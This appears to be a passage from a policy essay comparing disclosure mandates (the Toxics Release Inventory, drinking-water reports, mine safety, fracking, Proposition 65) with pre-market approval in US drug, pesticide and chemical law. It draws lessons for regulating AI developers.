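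Warnings may still protect nonsmokers indirectly, by persuading smokers to quit or to smoke elsewhere, but there is little evidence on whether this improves anyone's health. Akter, Islam and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Population-Level Tobacco Control Interventions and Health Outcomes*, searched for studies of any tobacco policy's effect on population health and found 144. Of these, 126 examined smoke-free laws, 14 examined taxes or prices, 12 examined programs that combined several measures, and one examined a minimum age for buying cigarettes. None examined pack warnings alone. This gap does not show that warnings fail, and because the review covered only health outcomes, it would have missed studies of whether warnings make people quit.

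The evidence for smoke-free laws, which forbid smoking in workplaces and other public places, is much stronger. Akter and colleagues pooled the studies with suitable data and found that the odds of a cardiovascular event, such as a heart attack or stroke, were about 10 percent lower after such laws. Hospital admissions for heart and lung disease also fell, as did deaths from respiratory disease. The reduction in the prevalence of respiratory disease and its symptoms was not statistically significant.

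Most of these studies compare a population before and after a law, the kind of comparison that misled people about Los Angeles's restaurant grades. They also count smokers, some of whom may have cut down because of the law. But the pattern recurs in many places, and there is more direct evidence about the people the laws were meant to protect. According to *Association of Indoor Smoke-Free Air Laws with Hospital Admissions*, comprehensive laws reduced exposure to smoke among workers in the affected workplaces and the general population. *Smokefree legislation effects on respiratory and sensory disorders* reviewed 50 papers. Of these, 26 covered symptoms such as coughing and red eyes, and 23 of those 26 were about workers. Most of the symptoms became significantly less common, especially where the laws were comprehensive.

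Information mattered here too, because lawmakers needed to know that other people's smoke was dangerous. *Ashtrays and Signage as Determinants of a Smoke-Free Legislation's Success* describes countries responding to research on secondhand smoke by adopting smoke-free laws, which the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty calls for. The research helped nonsmokers by reaching lawmakers who could forbid smoking indoors, so the waiter no longer had to rely on smokers reading the warning on the pack and caring about him.

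### Altruism, bargaining and overlap

The worked example may make customers too selfish, since many people will pay something to avoid hurting others. Such customers would raise s, as a lawsuit does, because the firm would lose sales by harming outsiders. But without any other pressure on the firm, s still has to exceed 0.4. With a million customers, the safeguard costs $40 per customer and is worth $8 to each. Every customer would have to pay another $32 for the sake of strangers, even if a rival sold the same product without the safeguard.

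Polinsky and Shavell cite Exxon's revenue after the Exxon Valdez spill as evidence of how customers behave. Revenue rose from $22.2 billion in the first quarter of 1989, when the tanker spilled oil off Alaska, to $23.6 billion in the next quarter. This is weak evidence, because oil prices and the season also affect revenue, and some drivers may have boycotted the company without changing the total much. It does suggest that a firm may not lose many sales even after a notorious accident. Buyers who do care can also be deceived, as many of Volkswagen's were.

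A second objection comes from the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that the people affected by a harm can sometimes solve it by bargaining. *The Problem of Social Cost* (Coase, 1960) discusses a London doctor who could not examine patients because of the noise from a confectioner's machinery next door. A court ordered the confectioner to stop. But if the machinery was worth more to the confectioner than quiet was to the doctor, the confectioner could have paid the doctor to put up with the noise. If the confectioner had won the case and quiet was worth more, the doctor could have paid him to stop. When bargaining costs nothing, the machinery runs only if it is worth more than the quiet, whoever wins in court.

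The same reasoning applies to the safeguard. The firm would lose $32 million by adding it, and outsiders would gain $80 million. Once outsiders know about the risk, they could offer the firm any amount between those two figures to add the safeguard, and both sides would be better off. This could well happen if the only outsider is a large company next door.

A bargain is much less likely with a million outsiders who each stand to gain $80. Coase says that a bargain requires finding the people to deal with, telling them the terms, negotiating, drawing up a contract and checking that everyone keeps to it. Disclosure makes only some of these steps easier. Each outsider would also do best by letting the others pay. Some outsiders cannot take part at all because nobody yet knows who they are, such as the patients whose records an attacker will steal next year. Coase thought economists tended to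 overrate government regulation, but he considered it particularly likely to help when a harm, such as smoke, affects many people.

Coase's argument is still useful to supporters of regulation as a warning that preventing harm to one side imposes a cost on the other, so the aim should be to avoid the more serious harm. If the safeguard cost $100 million and prevented only $88 million of harm, society would be better off without it. A high returned share would lead the firm to the right decision in both cases, but a rule that required the safeguard regardless of cost would not.

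The last objection is that customers and victims are often the same people. Drivers breathe exhaust, and users of a product may also suffer when other people misuse it. This overlap helps when the harm returns to the person who caused it, as when a smoker's own children breathe the smoke at home, but it helps much less when the harm is spread across many people. Suppose that a million drivers each own one car, and that a safeguard costs $40 per car and saves the owner $8 and the other drivers $80 between them. Every victim is a customer, yet an owner who buys the safeguard gets back only $8 of the $88 it saves. If every owner bought it, each would save $88 for $40. A well-informed driver could therefore refuse to buy the safeguard and still vote for a law requiring it in every car.

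## Disclosure aimed at neighbours, investors and officials

Along with customers, a plant's neighbours, shareholders, regulators and managers may read what the company discloses. These other readers do not have to buy the product, so their reaction does not depend on how much a buyer would pay to protect a stranger. The strongest evidence that disclosure can reduce third-party harm comes from rules that reach them.

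Neighbours can protest, complain to officials or call a newspaper. Investors may sell their shares if a report makes them expect fines, lawsuits or cleanup costs. Officials can use the figures to decide which plants to inspect and which chemicals to restrict. Pressure from any of these groups raises the returned share, s. Managers may respond even if s is zero, because when they have to add up a plant's waste for a report, they may discover that it includes material the firm paid for and could have used.

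### The Toxics Release Inventory

In December 1984, methyl isocyanate gas escaped from a chemical plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. A similar accident happened in West Virginia about six months later. EPA's *More on EPCRA* traces the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act of 1986 to these events. The Act was mainly about preparing for chemical emergencies, but Congress added a last-minute requirement that manufacturers tell the public each year how much of each listed toxic chemical they release (Graham and Miller, 2001, *Disclosure of Toxic Releases in the United States*). The EPA and most environmental groups took little interest in the requirement, because providing information seemed weak compared with pollution limits and strict penalties.

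The resulting database, the Toxics Release Inventory, covers routine releases, most of them intentional and legal. Each plant reports on a standard form how much of each chemical it released into the air and water, disposed of on land or injected underground. The original rules exempted plants with fewer than ten full-time employees. They also exempted any chemical that a plant manufactured or processed in amounts of 25,000 pounds or less, or used in some other way in amounts of 10,000 pounds or less. Plants may estimate their releases instead of measuring them. They report in pounds, with no adjustment for how toxic a chemical is or how many people breathe it.

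More than 19,000 plants reported by the first deadline in July 1988, according to EPA (2015). In 1985, Congressman Henry Waxman had estimated that industry released 80 million pounds of toxic chemicals into the air each year, and companies denounced the figure as paranoid. The inventory showed 2.7 billion pounds. Graham and Miller write that the early totals added momentum to the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990, which imposed new controls on toxic air emissions. In that case, disclosure helped outsiders by leading to a conduct rule, as research on secondhand smoke had.

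Investors also learned something new from the figures. Hamilton (1995), in *Pollution as News*, studied their release in June 1989 and found that print journalists were more likely to write about companies that reported more pollution. On the day the figures came out, shares in the reporting companies did worse than the market's movement would have predicted, and the average company lost $4.1 million in value. We cannot tell from the fall whether investors feared fines, expected cleanup costs or simply thought less of the management, and $4.1 million may be too little to change how a large company runs its plants.

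Local pressure is harder to measure, but companies behaved as if it mattered. The annual figures led to lists of top polluters, and Graham and Miller report that executives who responded aimed above all to get off the list before the next one appeared. In 1998, the advocacy group Environmental Defense launched Scorecard, a website where people could type in a zip code and see who was polluting their area. Almost immediately, the president of the chemical manufacturers' trade association warned its members that they would have to make further cuts. Campa's *Press and Leaks* (2012), which used data on 25,523 plants, found that having more newspapers nearby increased press coverage of a plant's emissions. Studies agree less about ordinary residents. Sanders notes that earlier studies found no effect on households' behaviour, but finds that additional inventory data changed their beliefs about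 local pollution.

### Why the fall in releases is hard to explain

Reported releases fell by 46 percent between 1988 and 1999, but Graham and Miller's analysis makes it much less certain that the inventory deserves the credit it often gets. Air releases fell by 61 percent, but the 1990 amendments had given companies another reason to cut them. Three pulp and paper mills accounted for 40 percent of the fall in releases to surface water. One had closed, one was running below capacity because demand was weak, and one had installed pollution controls under a legal settlement with the EPA. Releases could also rise for ordinary business reasons. When a major metal recycler raised its prices in the mid-1990s, plants sent their metal waste to landfills instead.

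In 1999, 50 of almost 21,000 manufacturing plants accounted for 31 percent of releases, so a few large plants can move the national total.

The rival explanations are also incomplete. *Retrospective Analyses Are Hard*, a study of the EPA's rules under the 1990 amendments, found that plants in petroleum refining, pharmaceuticals and wood furniture made little or no additional reduction in response. Regulation probably explains less of the decline in those industries than its timing suggests.

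Nobody collected comparable figures before the inventory began, and releases may already have been falling. The rule also took effect nationwide at once, so researchers have no similar unaffected plants for comparison. *Internalizing Externalities* (Bonetti, Leuz and Michelon, 2025) calls the evidence on the inventory mixed and hard to attribute to the disclosure mandate.

It is also unclear how much the fall in pounds released improved health. A company gets as much credit for cutting a pound of a mild irritant as for cutting a pound of a carcinogen. Bae, Wilcoxen and Popp (2008), in *Information Disclosure Policy*, compared what state governments did with the data. States that distributed the raw figures reduced the pounds released but had little effect on health risks. Risks fell significantly in states that processed the data into more refined reports and analysis. This matches the third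 condition, that someone takes the report in, and suggests that an expert intermediary may have to do much of the interpreting.

### Drinking water and mines

Researchers can learn more when a disclosure rule covers some firms and not others. They measure the change at covered firms and subtract the change at similar firms that are not covered. If violations fell by ten at the covered firms and by four at the others, they would attribute a drop of six to the rule. This method, called difference-in-differences, works only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the rule.

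From 1998, American water utilities had to send their customers an annual report on contaminants and violations. *The impacts of the "right to know"* (Bennear and Olmstead, 2008) followed 517 water systems in a single state, Massachusetts, from 1990 to 2003 and found that the reports reduced violations at large utilities. *Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States?* (Baker, Bennear and Olmstead, 2022) studied 46,900 systems across the country from 1990 to 2001.

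The national study compared utilities whose duties differed because of their size. Systems with 500 or fewer customers had to provide the report only on request. Larger ones had to publish it, for instance in a local newspaper. Those with at least 10,000 customers had to mail it, and those with at least 100,000 also had to post it online. Baker and colleagues matched systems that had to publish with similar ones that did not. Publishing reduced health-related violations by about 33 percent, or 0.039 per system per year from an average of 0.119. The effect was still present in 2001, the fourth year. Mailing and online posting had no consistent additional effect.

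Customer pressure is an unlikely explanation. Households had no other piped supply, and switching to bottled water would barely reduce their water use, because people drink only a few percent of the tap water they buy. If voters had forced the improvement, the effect should have varied with local income, education or politics, but Baker and colleagues found no consistent sign of that. They think managers most likely learned to run their systems better. Managers already knew about violations, because utilities had been reporting them to the EPA for years, but publication may have made managers try harder to prevent them.

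The national result has some weak points. States did not correctly report about a quarter of health-related violations to the EPA. When Baker and colleagues left out utilities with more than 10,000 customers, the effect disappeared in their fuller model, so large utilities may account for much of it. They also could not check whether utilities sampled strategically to avoid recording violations, as earlier research found that some had done. They did test whether utilities killed more germs by adding disinfectants that produce possible carcinogens, and found no evidence of it.

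Evidence on disclosure to investors comes from mining. The Dodd-Frank Act, the main American financial reform after the 2008 crisis, requires mine owners registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to include their safety records in their financial reports. These records were already public, so the rule only put them where investors would see them. Christensen, Floyd and colleagues compared these owners' mines with mines whose owners were not registered and found that safety citations and injuries both fell by about 11 percent. Woody reports in *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change* that another version of the study, covering 151 registered owners, put the fall in injuries at 13 percent. Productivity also fell, apparently as a result of the extra safety.

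An earlier draft, *Can Securities Regulation Solve Social Problems?*, measured how shares reacted when a company disclosed an imminent-danger order, a serious safety sanction. The average company lost 0.39 percent of its value. For a company worth $2 billion, that would be $7.8 million, enough to pay for some safety work but far below the cost of a major disaster. Registered owners may also differ from other owners in ways that affect safety, although the method removes constant differences.

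### Fracking, where federal limits were few

Water utilities and mines already had to meet safety standards, so those studies measure what disclosure adds to conduct rules. Studying fracking comes closer to testing disclosure alone, because Congress had exempted most of it from federal rules on underground injection. In fracking, operators pump fluid into deep rock to crack it and release oil or gas. Starting around 2010, states began to require operators to publish the location and operator of each new well and the chemicals in the fluid. The states did so in different years, so Bonetti and colleagues could compare them.

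The researchers used 325,351 water readings, taken between 2006 and 2019 in 2,209 watersheds across 16 states, to track four salts that are concentrated in fracking wastewater. They compared watersheds that had fracking wells with nearby ones that did not, before and after each state's disclosure rule. Salt concentrations fell by 9 to 14 percent. The fall was statistically significant for chloride, barium and strontium, but generally not for bromide. Concentrations normally jump three to six months after drilling begins, when a new well produces a lot of wastewater, and these jumps shrank by 22 percent. Spills and leaks also became less likely. Operators drilled only slightly fewer wells, so most of the improvement came from handling wastewater more carefully.

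Several checks support the result. Salt did not fall significantly in watersheds that had only conventional drilling, which the rules did not cover. The result also held when Bonetti and colleagues accounted for other state rules on drilling and wastewater. The readings came from public water monitoring, so operators could not have produced the improvement by changing their own reports.

Public pressure seems to have caused much of the change. After the rules took effect, local news coverage, protests and volunteering at anti-fracking groups all increased. Water quality improved more in counties with a local newspaper or environmental group, and in areas where publicly traded companies owned more of the wells. This is the best evidence that disclosure can protect outsiders through pressure from people who are not customers.

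The evidence from fracking disclosure has two important limits. In earlier research, salt levels near fracking wells were well below toxic limits, so the health benefit of disclosure may be small. Operators also had reason to fear regulation even where it was light, because some of their critics wanted a ban and New York was publicly debating one. Part of disclosure's apparent effect may therefore have come from the threat of a conduct rule.

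The forms listed the chemicals that went down the well, but the main danger to rivers was the salty wastewater that came up, and nobody could easily trace polluted water to a particular operator. Still, the forms showed where the wells were and who ran them, which seems to have been enough for local groups to organise.

The harm from greenhouse gases is shared even more widely. Bonetti and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Tomar, which found that the US Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program reduced emissions, mainly because companies compared their figures and learned from one another. The fall in reported emissions since 2011 again overstates the effect of disclosure, since the EPA attributes it largely to power companies burning less coal. The program has also proved fragile. The Environmental Integrity Project, a campaign group, published the 2024 figures itself in *EIP Releases 2024 Industrial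 Greenhouse Gas Data After Trump Halts Reporting Program* because the EPA had not released them on its usual schedule.

### Changing the product to avoid a warning

California's Proposition 65, which voters adopted in 1986, requires businesses to warn people before exposing them to listed chemicals, according to the Center for Progressive Reform. Manufacturers can avoid the warning by reducing or replacing the chemical, and many have changed their products for this reason. These changes protect people who never read labels, including the buyer's children and the workers who make the product.

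Critics complain that the warnings appear on so many products and buildings that people ignore them. This is Ben-Shahar's problem of overused attention, and it is a good objection to the warnings as advice. It is a weaker objection to their effect on manufacturers, who may want to avoid a warning even if shoppers barely notice it. However, a business can post a sign as a precaution without finding out whether it needs one, and then readers learn little and nobody makes the product safer. Courts also limit which warnings a state can compel. Manufacturers who reformulate a product may replace a listed chemical with a harmful one that is not on the list.

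### Reductions on paper

The Toxics Release Inventory also tempted companies to switch to unlisted chemicals. Companies could improve their figures without changing anything at the plant, too. Graham and Miller explain that a plant might report an activity as recycling one year and reclassify it the next as "in-process recovery", which it did not have to report. They cite a study that attributed half of the reductions in reported waste between 1991 and 1994 to reporting changes like this. *Are toxics release inventory reductions real?* (1998) presented a telephone survey that tried to separate real changes in plants' operations from changes in production levels. Reporting changes can also make a company look worse. When pulp and paper companies adopted new estimating methods for 1994, some mills' reported methanol emissions rose tenfold.

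The reporting thresholds create another kind of false reduction. If a plant that uses 10,500 pounds of a solvent and releases 2,000 pounds of it cuts its use to 9,900 pounds, it no longer has to report. The 2,000 pounds then disappear from the inventory, even though the plant may still release almost as much. Bennear (2008), in *What do we really know?*, estimated that such non-reporting could explain up to 40 percent of the fall in reported releases in Massachusetts. It could also put plants in the wrong quarter of the rankings up to 45 percent of the time, which matters when public pressure depends on lists of the worst polluters.

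de Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, checked companies' reports against the EPA's own air monitors. The monitors did not always show drops as large as the ones that plants reported. De Marchi and Hamilton also looked at the first digit of each reported number. In many naturally occurring sets of data, the share of numbers that begin with the digit d is about log₁₀(1 + 1/d), a pattern known as Benford's law. About 30 percent start with 1 and fewer than 5 percent with 9. Invented or carelessly estimated figures often lack this pattern. The companies' figures for lead and nitric acid lacked it, which suggests that plants were not reporting these emissions accurately. Accuracy can improve, though. Zahren, Iverson and colleagues (2014), in *Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved*, later used the same law to study lead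 reports and found that they had become more reliable.

Some reporting errors are accidental, and they can last for years. A Boeing factory in Portland, Oregon, mistakenly reported that its releases of chromium compounds into the air rose from 164 pounds in 2015 to 1,954 pounds in 2016 and 5,556 pounds in 2017. There was no increase. Boeing had counted the chromium in all the materials it bought and forgotten to subtract what stayed on its planes or in its pollution controls. EPA staff had asked the factory about its figures, and the factory told them the data were accurate. Some forms of chromium cause cancer, so the figures should have alarmed people, but when reporters at the news organisation ProPublica interviewed 39 people, including workers at the factory, none had heard of the reported increase.

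ProPublica then tried to contact the 200 plants that seemed to pose the greatest cancer risk. Of the 109 that responded, 29 percent said their reports contained errors. That share cannot be applied to the whole inventory, because checking plants with alarming figures will mostly catch over-reporting. But the Boeing case shows that a frightening number can be published four years in a row without anyone reacting to it.

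### What AI reports would need

The cases with good results have several things in common.

| | What the reports count | Whom they identify | Who seems to respond | Legal limits behind them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drinking water | Violations of health standards | The utility | Managers | Contaminant limits |
| Mines | Safety citations and orders | The mine's owner | Investors | Safety rules and inspections |
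| Fracking | Wells and the chemicals used in them | The well's operator | Local groups and newspapers | Few federal limits, some state rules and the threat of bans |

Some AI harms could fit this pattern. A state can count critical safety incidents, which California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report, and publish each developer's total every year. Journalists and investors could then compare developers, as they compared chemical companies in 1989.

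Disclosure rules that count past events work badly for rare disasters, because there are usually none to count. Suppose one developer has a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe each year and another has a 5 percent chance. The first has about a 90 percent chance of going ten years without one (0.99¹⁰), and the second has about a 60 percent chance (0.95¹⁰). Ten years of reports without a catastrophe would therefore do little to show which developer is safer. A single year's report from a chemical plant is informative because the plant releases something almost every day.

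Developers can report safety test results instead, but test scores have no standard unit like the pound, and a developer can change its score by changing the test. Outsiders can check some results by testing models that are on sale, much as scientists sampled rivers near fracking wells, but outsiders cannot test models that a company uses only internally.

It can also be hard to identify who is responsible. A hospital whose records are stolen may never learn whether the attacker used an AI model, let alone which one. The fracking study suggests that disclosure can work even when outsiders cannot trace a particular harm, but the people near a well knew they were at risk and could meet and organise. People at risk from an AI model may live anywhere, and most cannot know that it will harm them. They would have to rely on investors, journalists and officials to act for them, and officials need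 a rule to enforce. A water utility that reports a violation has broken a legal limit, but under SB 53 even an honest and alarming report may give the state no grounds to stop a model's release.

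## How food, drug and pesticide law moved from labels to approval

For three decades, American drug inspectors had similarly limited powers. The Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906 let them act against a medicine with a false label, but usually not against a poisonous one with an accurate label. According to *Part I* of the Food and Drug Administration's history of its own powers, the law relied on labeling and did not require approval before sale. Drug labels could not be false or misleading, and they had to state the amount of any of eleven dangerous ingredients, including alcohol, heroin and cocaine. The Act was stricter about food, where it also banned added ingredients that posed a health hazard.

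Even false claims were hard to stop. In 1911 the Supreme Court ruled that the 1906 Act did not cover lies about what a medicine could cure. Congress amended it the next year, but prosecutors then had to prove that the seller intended to defraud. Cavers, a law professor who had helped draft the bill that eventually replaced the Act, describes in *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938* a horse liniment sold as a treatment for tuberculosis. The government spent $75,000 and ten years getting that claim off the label.

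Accurate labels did not make a drug safe either. Radithor, a tonic, contained the radium its buyers had paid for, and it killed users slowly and painfully. The FDA's *Part II* lists it among the products that were legal at the time.

### The elixir that contained no alcohol

Doctors had safely used sulfanilamide, a new drug for streptococcal infections, for some time as a tablet and a powder. S.E. Massengill, a Tennessee company, decided to sell it as a liquid, and in 1937 its chief chemist, Harold Watkins, found that it would dissolve in diethylene glycol, which is normally used as antifreeze and destroys the kidneys. The company checked the mixture for flavor, appearance and fragrance but not for toxicity, and sent out 633 shipments (Ballentine, 1981, *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*). The solvent made up 72 percent of the product, according to the recipe in Global Health NOW's *Elixir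 Sulfanilamide*.

The company had made 240 gallons, and patients swallowed just under six before inspectors recovered the rest. Seventy-one adults and 34 children died, according to Akst's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*. One Mississippi doctor with more than 25 years in practice lost six patients, including his best friend.

The company first sent telegrams asking salesmen, druggists and doctors to return the product, but did not tell them that it could kill. It sent a stronger warning after the FDA insisted. The agency put nearly all of its 239 inspectors and chemists on the search, but it could legally seize the bottles only on a technicality. "Elixir" implied a solution in alcohol, and this one contained none, so the product was misbranded. If Massengill had called it a "solution", Ballentine writes, the FDA could not have charged the company with anything.

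Better disclosure might have saved some of these people. The label did not mention diethylene glycol. If it had, a doctor could have found reports in medical journals that the chemical was toxic, though the parents of a child with a sore throat could have done much less with the information. But disclosure had already failed at the first of the six conditions, because Massengill did not know that its product was poisonous. It had not checked, so a duty to report known dangers would not have required it to report this one.

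Congress had been considering a ban on dangerous drugs since 1933, but Cavers thought the deaths could well have happened even if it had passed. The ban would have given inspectors a better reason to seize the elixir, but only after someone had discovered what it did.

### From sixty days' silence to approval

Congress responded by making firms test new drugs before selling them, which the 1906 Act had not required. The 1938 Act required a manufacturer to send the government an application with full reports of its safety investigations, the drug's composition and its proposed label (U.S. Congress, 1938). The government had to refuse the application if the tests were inadequate or if it had too little information to tell whether the drug was safe.

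The new system still favored the applicant in one respect. An application took effect automatically on the sixtieth day after filing unless officials refused it or postponed the decision, and they could postpone it no later than the 180th day. A drug could therefore reach the market because an overworked or inattentive agency had failed to act in time.

The next change followed the thalidomide disaster. Thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe deformities in thousands of babies outside the United States whose mothers had taken it during pregnancy. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, kept it off the American market by repeatedly asking the manufacturer for better evidence. So the 1938 Act worked as Congress had intended, but it let companies send unapproved drugs to doctors for testing with few controls, and doctors did not have to tell patients that a drug was experimental. The FDA found 17 American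 cases of birth defects linked to thalidomide, according to *Part 1* of its account of the 1962 law.

The *Drug Amendments of 1962* required companies to get FDA approval before selling a drug, so they could no longer sell one just because the agency had not objected. Manufacturers had to provide "substantial evidence" that the drug worked, from adequate and well-controlled studies by qualified experts. Researchers generally had to obtain patients' consent, and companies had to keep records of how a drug performed after approval. If new evidence showed an imminent hazard to public health, the government could suspend approval immediately.

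### Birds, rivers and farm workers

American pesticide law also focused on the buyer at first. But unlike patients, who can at least look at the medicine bottle, most of the people and animals that a pesticide reaches never see its container.

The Insecticide Act of 1910 addressed fraud against farmers. Some products were too weak to kill insects, and others were strong enough to kill the crop. *Pesticide Problems, Part I* (Hockenberry, Endres and Coppess, 2026) describes a 1910 congressional hearing where a member asked whether the chemicals might hurt birds. The law's chief advocate dismissed the idea, another member made a joke about naturalists, and the hearing returned to whether the products worked.

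The Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act of 1947 required manufacturers to register each product with the Department of Agriculture and to warn on labels of dangers to people and other vertebrates. But registration gave the department little control. A manufacturer could register a rejected product "under protest" and continue to sell it, according to the Hawaii Department of Agriculture and Biosecurity's *History and Overview of Pesticide Regulations*. Congress closed this loophole in 1964 by letting the department refuse to register unsafe or ineffective products.

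People who ate the crops were the first outsiders to get stronger protection. In 1952 a House committee reported that the insecticide DDT was accumulating in the tissues of the general population. No one had linked it to deaths, but the committee argued that Congress should not need death records to justify precautions. Since 1938 the FDA had been able to limit pesticide residues on food, but the procedure was so cumbersome that the agency set limits only once in 15 years. From 1954, a manufacturer whose pesticide left a residue on food had to show the FDA that the residue was safe before registering the product, so consumers' protection did not depend on knowing which pesticide a grower had used.

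A few years later, the debate widened to include wildlife. In 1958 Congress began funding research on how pesticides affected fish and wildlife, and in 1962 the biologist Rachel Carson published *Silent Spring*, which described the damage for a general audience. She testified before a Senate subcommittee in June 1963. That autumn, millions of fish died in the lower Mississippi, and federal scientists traced the deaths to endrin, another insecticide. In 1969 Cesar Chavez, who led the farm workers' union, told senators about fieldworkers poisoned by pesticides. Pickers who enter a field days after spraying may never learn what is on the leaves, and those who do know may need the wages too much to refuse the work.

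Like environmentalists, President Nixon wanted pesticide law to go beyond labels. In *Special Message to the Congress Proposing the 1971 Environmental Program*, Nixon (1971) told Congress that the law gave the government no authority over how people used pesticides and that nobody could ensure that users read or obeyed the label. He pointed to falling numbers of several bird species. He proposed letting only approved applicators use the more dangerous products and requiring an approved consultant's permission for some of them.

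In June 1972 the EPA cancelled almost all remaining uses of DDT on American crops. The 1947 Act was still in force, so the agency had to treat the products as misbranded, as the FDA had done with the elixir. In effect, it found that no directions on a label could make those uses safe.

Congress rewrote the Act that October. The EPA now had to prevent "unreasonable adverse effects" on people and the environment, weighing the costs and benefits of each use, according to AgGateway's *Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act*. Harm to birds or rivers could therefore count against a product even if it worked perfectly for the farmer. The agency could also restrict who used a product and where. Manufacturers had to carry more of the burden of proof, according to an EPA account quoted in Cry Wolf Project's *Environmental Pesticide Control Act (FEPCA) of 1972*, although the House had voted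 221 to 152 against putting the burden on them in November 1971. The League of Conservation Voters' *1971 Scorecard Vote* (1971) records that the Nixon administration also lobbied against the change.

The label still matters, and it can now work against injured people. In June 2026, in *Monsanto v. Durnell*, a case about the weedkiller Roundup, the Supreme Court ruled that the federal pesticide law blocks lawsuits claiming that a label should have carried another warning. Hockenberry and colleagues, who are critics of the law, argue that manufacturers can also use the label to blame the farmer, by saying that he must have ignored the directions. The ruling itself lowers the returned share, s, so more depends on whether the agency got its decision right.

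### When the agency has to prove the danger

Nixon's 1971 message also proposed controls on industrial chemicals, which Congress passed in 1976 as the Toxic Substances Control Act. DuPont should have reported its contaminated water under this law. The Act also gave the EPA power to restrict or ban chemicals, so it is a conduct rule, though it was a weak one for forty years.

The Toxic Substances Control Act let companies go on using about 62,000 chemicals already on the market, including DuPont's PFOA, without first showing that they were safe. A company with a new chemical had to notify the EPA 90 days before making it and hand over any test results it had, but it did not have to run tests. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2005 that about 85 percent of these notices contained no health or safety test data. The EPA could order tests,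 but it first had to show that the chemical might pose an unreasonable risk or that many people would be exposed to it, and it often needed the missing data to do so. Companies had a strong incentive not to test their chemicals, because the results could only give the agency reasons to act against them.

Asbestos showed how hard it was to restrict a chemical even with plenty of evidence. The EPA spent ten years preparing a ban on most uses and issued it in 1989. Two years later a federal appeals court overturned most of it, partly because the agency had not shown that the ban was the "least burdensome" way to reduce the risk, as the Act required. The agency then largely stopped trying to ban existing chemicals under this power.

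In 2016, Congress dropped the Act's "least burdensome" test, made it easier for the EPA to order studies and required the agency to make a finding on each new chemical before a company could produce it. In 2024, 35 years after its first attempt, the agency banned the only form of asbestos that American companies still imported, though it gave some users years to phase it out.

The European Union had already made companies responsible for producing the evidence. Its REACH regulation, which took effect in 2007, includes an article titled "No data, no market". A company that makes or imports at least a tonne of a substance a year must register information on its hazards, and must provide more tests for larger quantities. The laws differ most in how they treat a product that nobody has studied.

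| Law | Before a firm could sell something new | If nobody knew whether it was safe |
|---|---|---|
| US drug law, 1906 | It had to label the drug truthfully | The firm could sell it |
| US drug law, 1938 | It had to submit safety tests and wait | Officials had to refuse it, but their silence let it through |
| US drug law, 1962 | It needed approval for safety and effectiveness | The firm could not sell it |
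| US chemicals law, 1976 | It had to give notice and hand over any tests it had | The firm could usually sell it |
| US chemicals law, 2016 | It needed a finding from the EPA | The EPA had to limit or forbid it until it had enough data |
| EU chemicals law, 2007 | It had to register data on hazards | The firm could not sell it |

REACH is less strict than its slogan suggests, because a company can register a substance without any authority judging it safe. The European Chemicals Agency checks every submission for completeness but has to examine only a fraction in depth, so a company can submit poor data and keep selling the substance. Stronger controls apply to substances that the authorities identify as especially dangerous.

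### What approval costs

Approval can also hurt people by keeping useful products from them. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman published an influential attack on the 1962 drug amendments. He found that the number of new chemical entities, drugs with an active ingredient new to the American market, had fallen from more than 40 a year to about 16. He used the earlier relationship between new drugs and market size to estimate how many would have appeared without the law, and he blamed the law for almost all of the decline.

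Peltzman also looked for evidence that the amendments had helped patients by removing worthless drugs. If they had, doctors should have found the new drugs introduced after the amendments better than those introduced before, but he saw little sign of this in what they prescribed. He concluded that doctors had already been quick to abandon drugs that didn't work. He estimated that the amendments cost patients as much as a 5 to 10 percent tax on their prescriptions.

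Other economists disputed his methods, and two later findings weaken his conclusion. In 1978, Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas found that the number of new drugs per dollar of research had fallen about sixfold in the United States during the 1960s. It had also fallen about threefold in Britain, where the 1962 law did not apply, so regulation probably explains only part of the American decline. The FDA had to review the drugs it had allowed onto the market between 1938 and 1962, when manufacturers had to show only that their drugs were safe. By 1984 it had judged 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective, and doctors had evidently not stopped using all of them.

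Peltzman was still right that delay does harm. Philipson and colleagues (2008) studied a 1992 law under which drug companies paid fees so that the FDA could hire more reviewers. They estimated that quicker approvals saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, and that at most about 56,000 were lost to drugs later withdrawn as unsafe. Their result supports faster reviews, but it does not show that the country would do better without reviews. The Congressional Research Service's *How FDA Approves Drugs and Regulates Their Safety and Effectiveness* describes several faster routes that the FDA now has for drugs that address an unmet need.

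In *Assuring the Safety of New Drugs* (1956), Smith, who then ran the FDA branch that reviewed new drugs, admitted that most of them might have been safe without any approval law. Companies had withdrawn about 500 of the 10,350 applications made since 1938, usually after the agency objected that they had not shown the drug to be safe. Smith thought the system was justified if it prevented even rare injuries, but that is hard to accept without knowing how much delay the reviews caused.

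Peltzman's argument also depends on buyers finding out, and caring, whether a product works. It is therefore much stronger against requiring drugs to be effective than against controlling an insecticide that kills fish downstream.

Approved drugs still need labels. The 1938 Act required directions for use and warnings, and officials judged a drug under the conditions that its label prescribed. A dose that is safe for an adult may kill a child, and approval cannot prevent that unless someone tells the parents. Smith warned that careful labeling helps only if people read it, and that doctors could become familiar with only a few of the many new drugs.

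### How far the parallel with AI holds

The elixir case is a good argument against relying on disclosure when a developer has not tested for a danger. A developer required only to publish what it knows could still release the model, but under a rule like the 1938 Act, the missing tests would be a reason to delay release. This argument does not depend on AI models resembling drugs.

The rest of it does, and the resemblance is poor there. A drug has a fixed composition. Smith explained that a new ingredient, a new dose or even a new use could turn an old drug into a "new drug" that needed its own application. A developer can change an AI model after release, and customers can give it new instructions, connect it to other software or, if they have a copy, train it further. An agency could not keep up if each of these changes needed a new application, but if none did, its approval would apply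 to a version that people no longer used.

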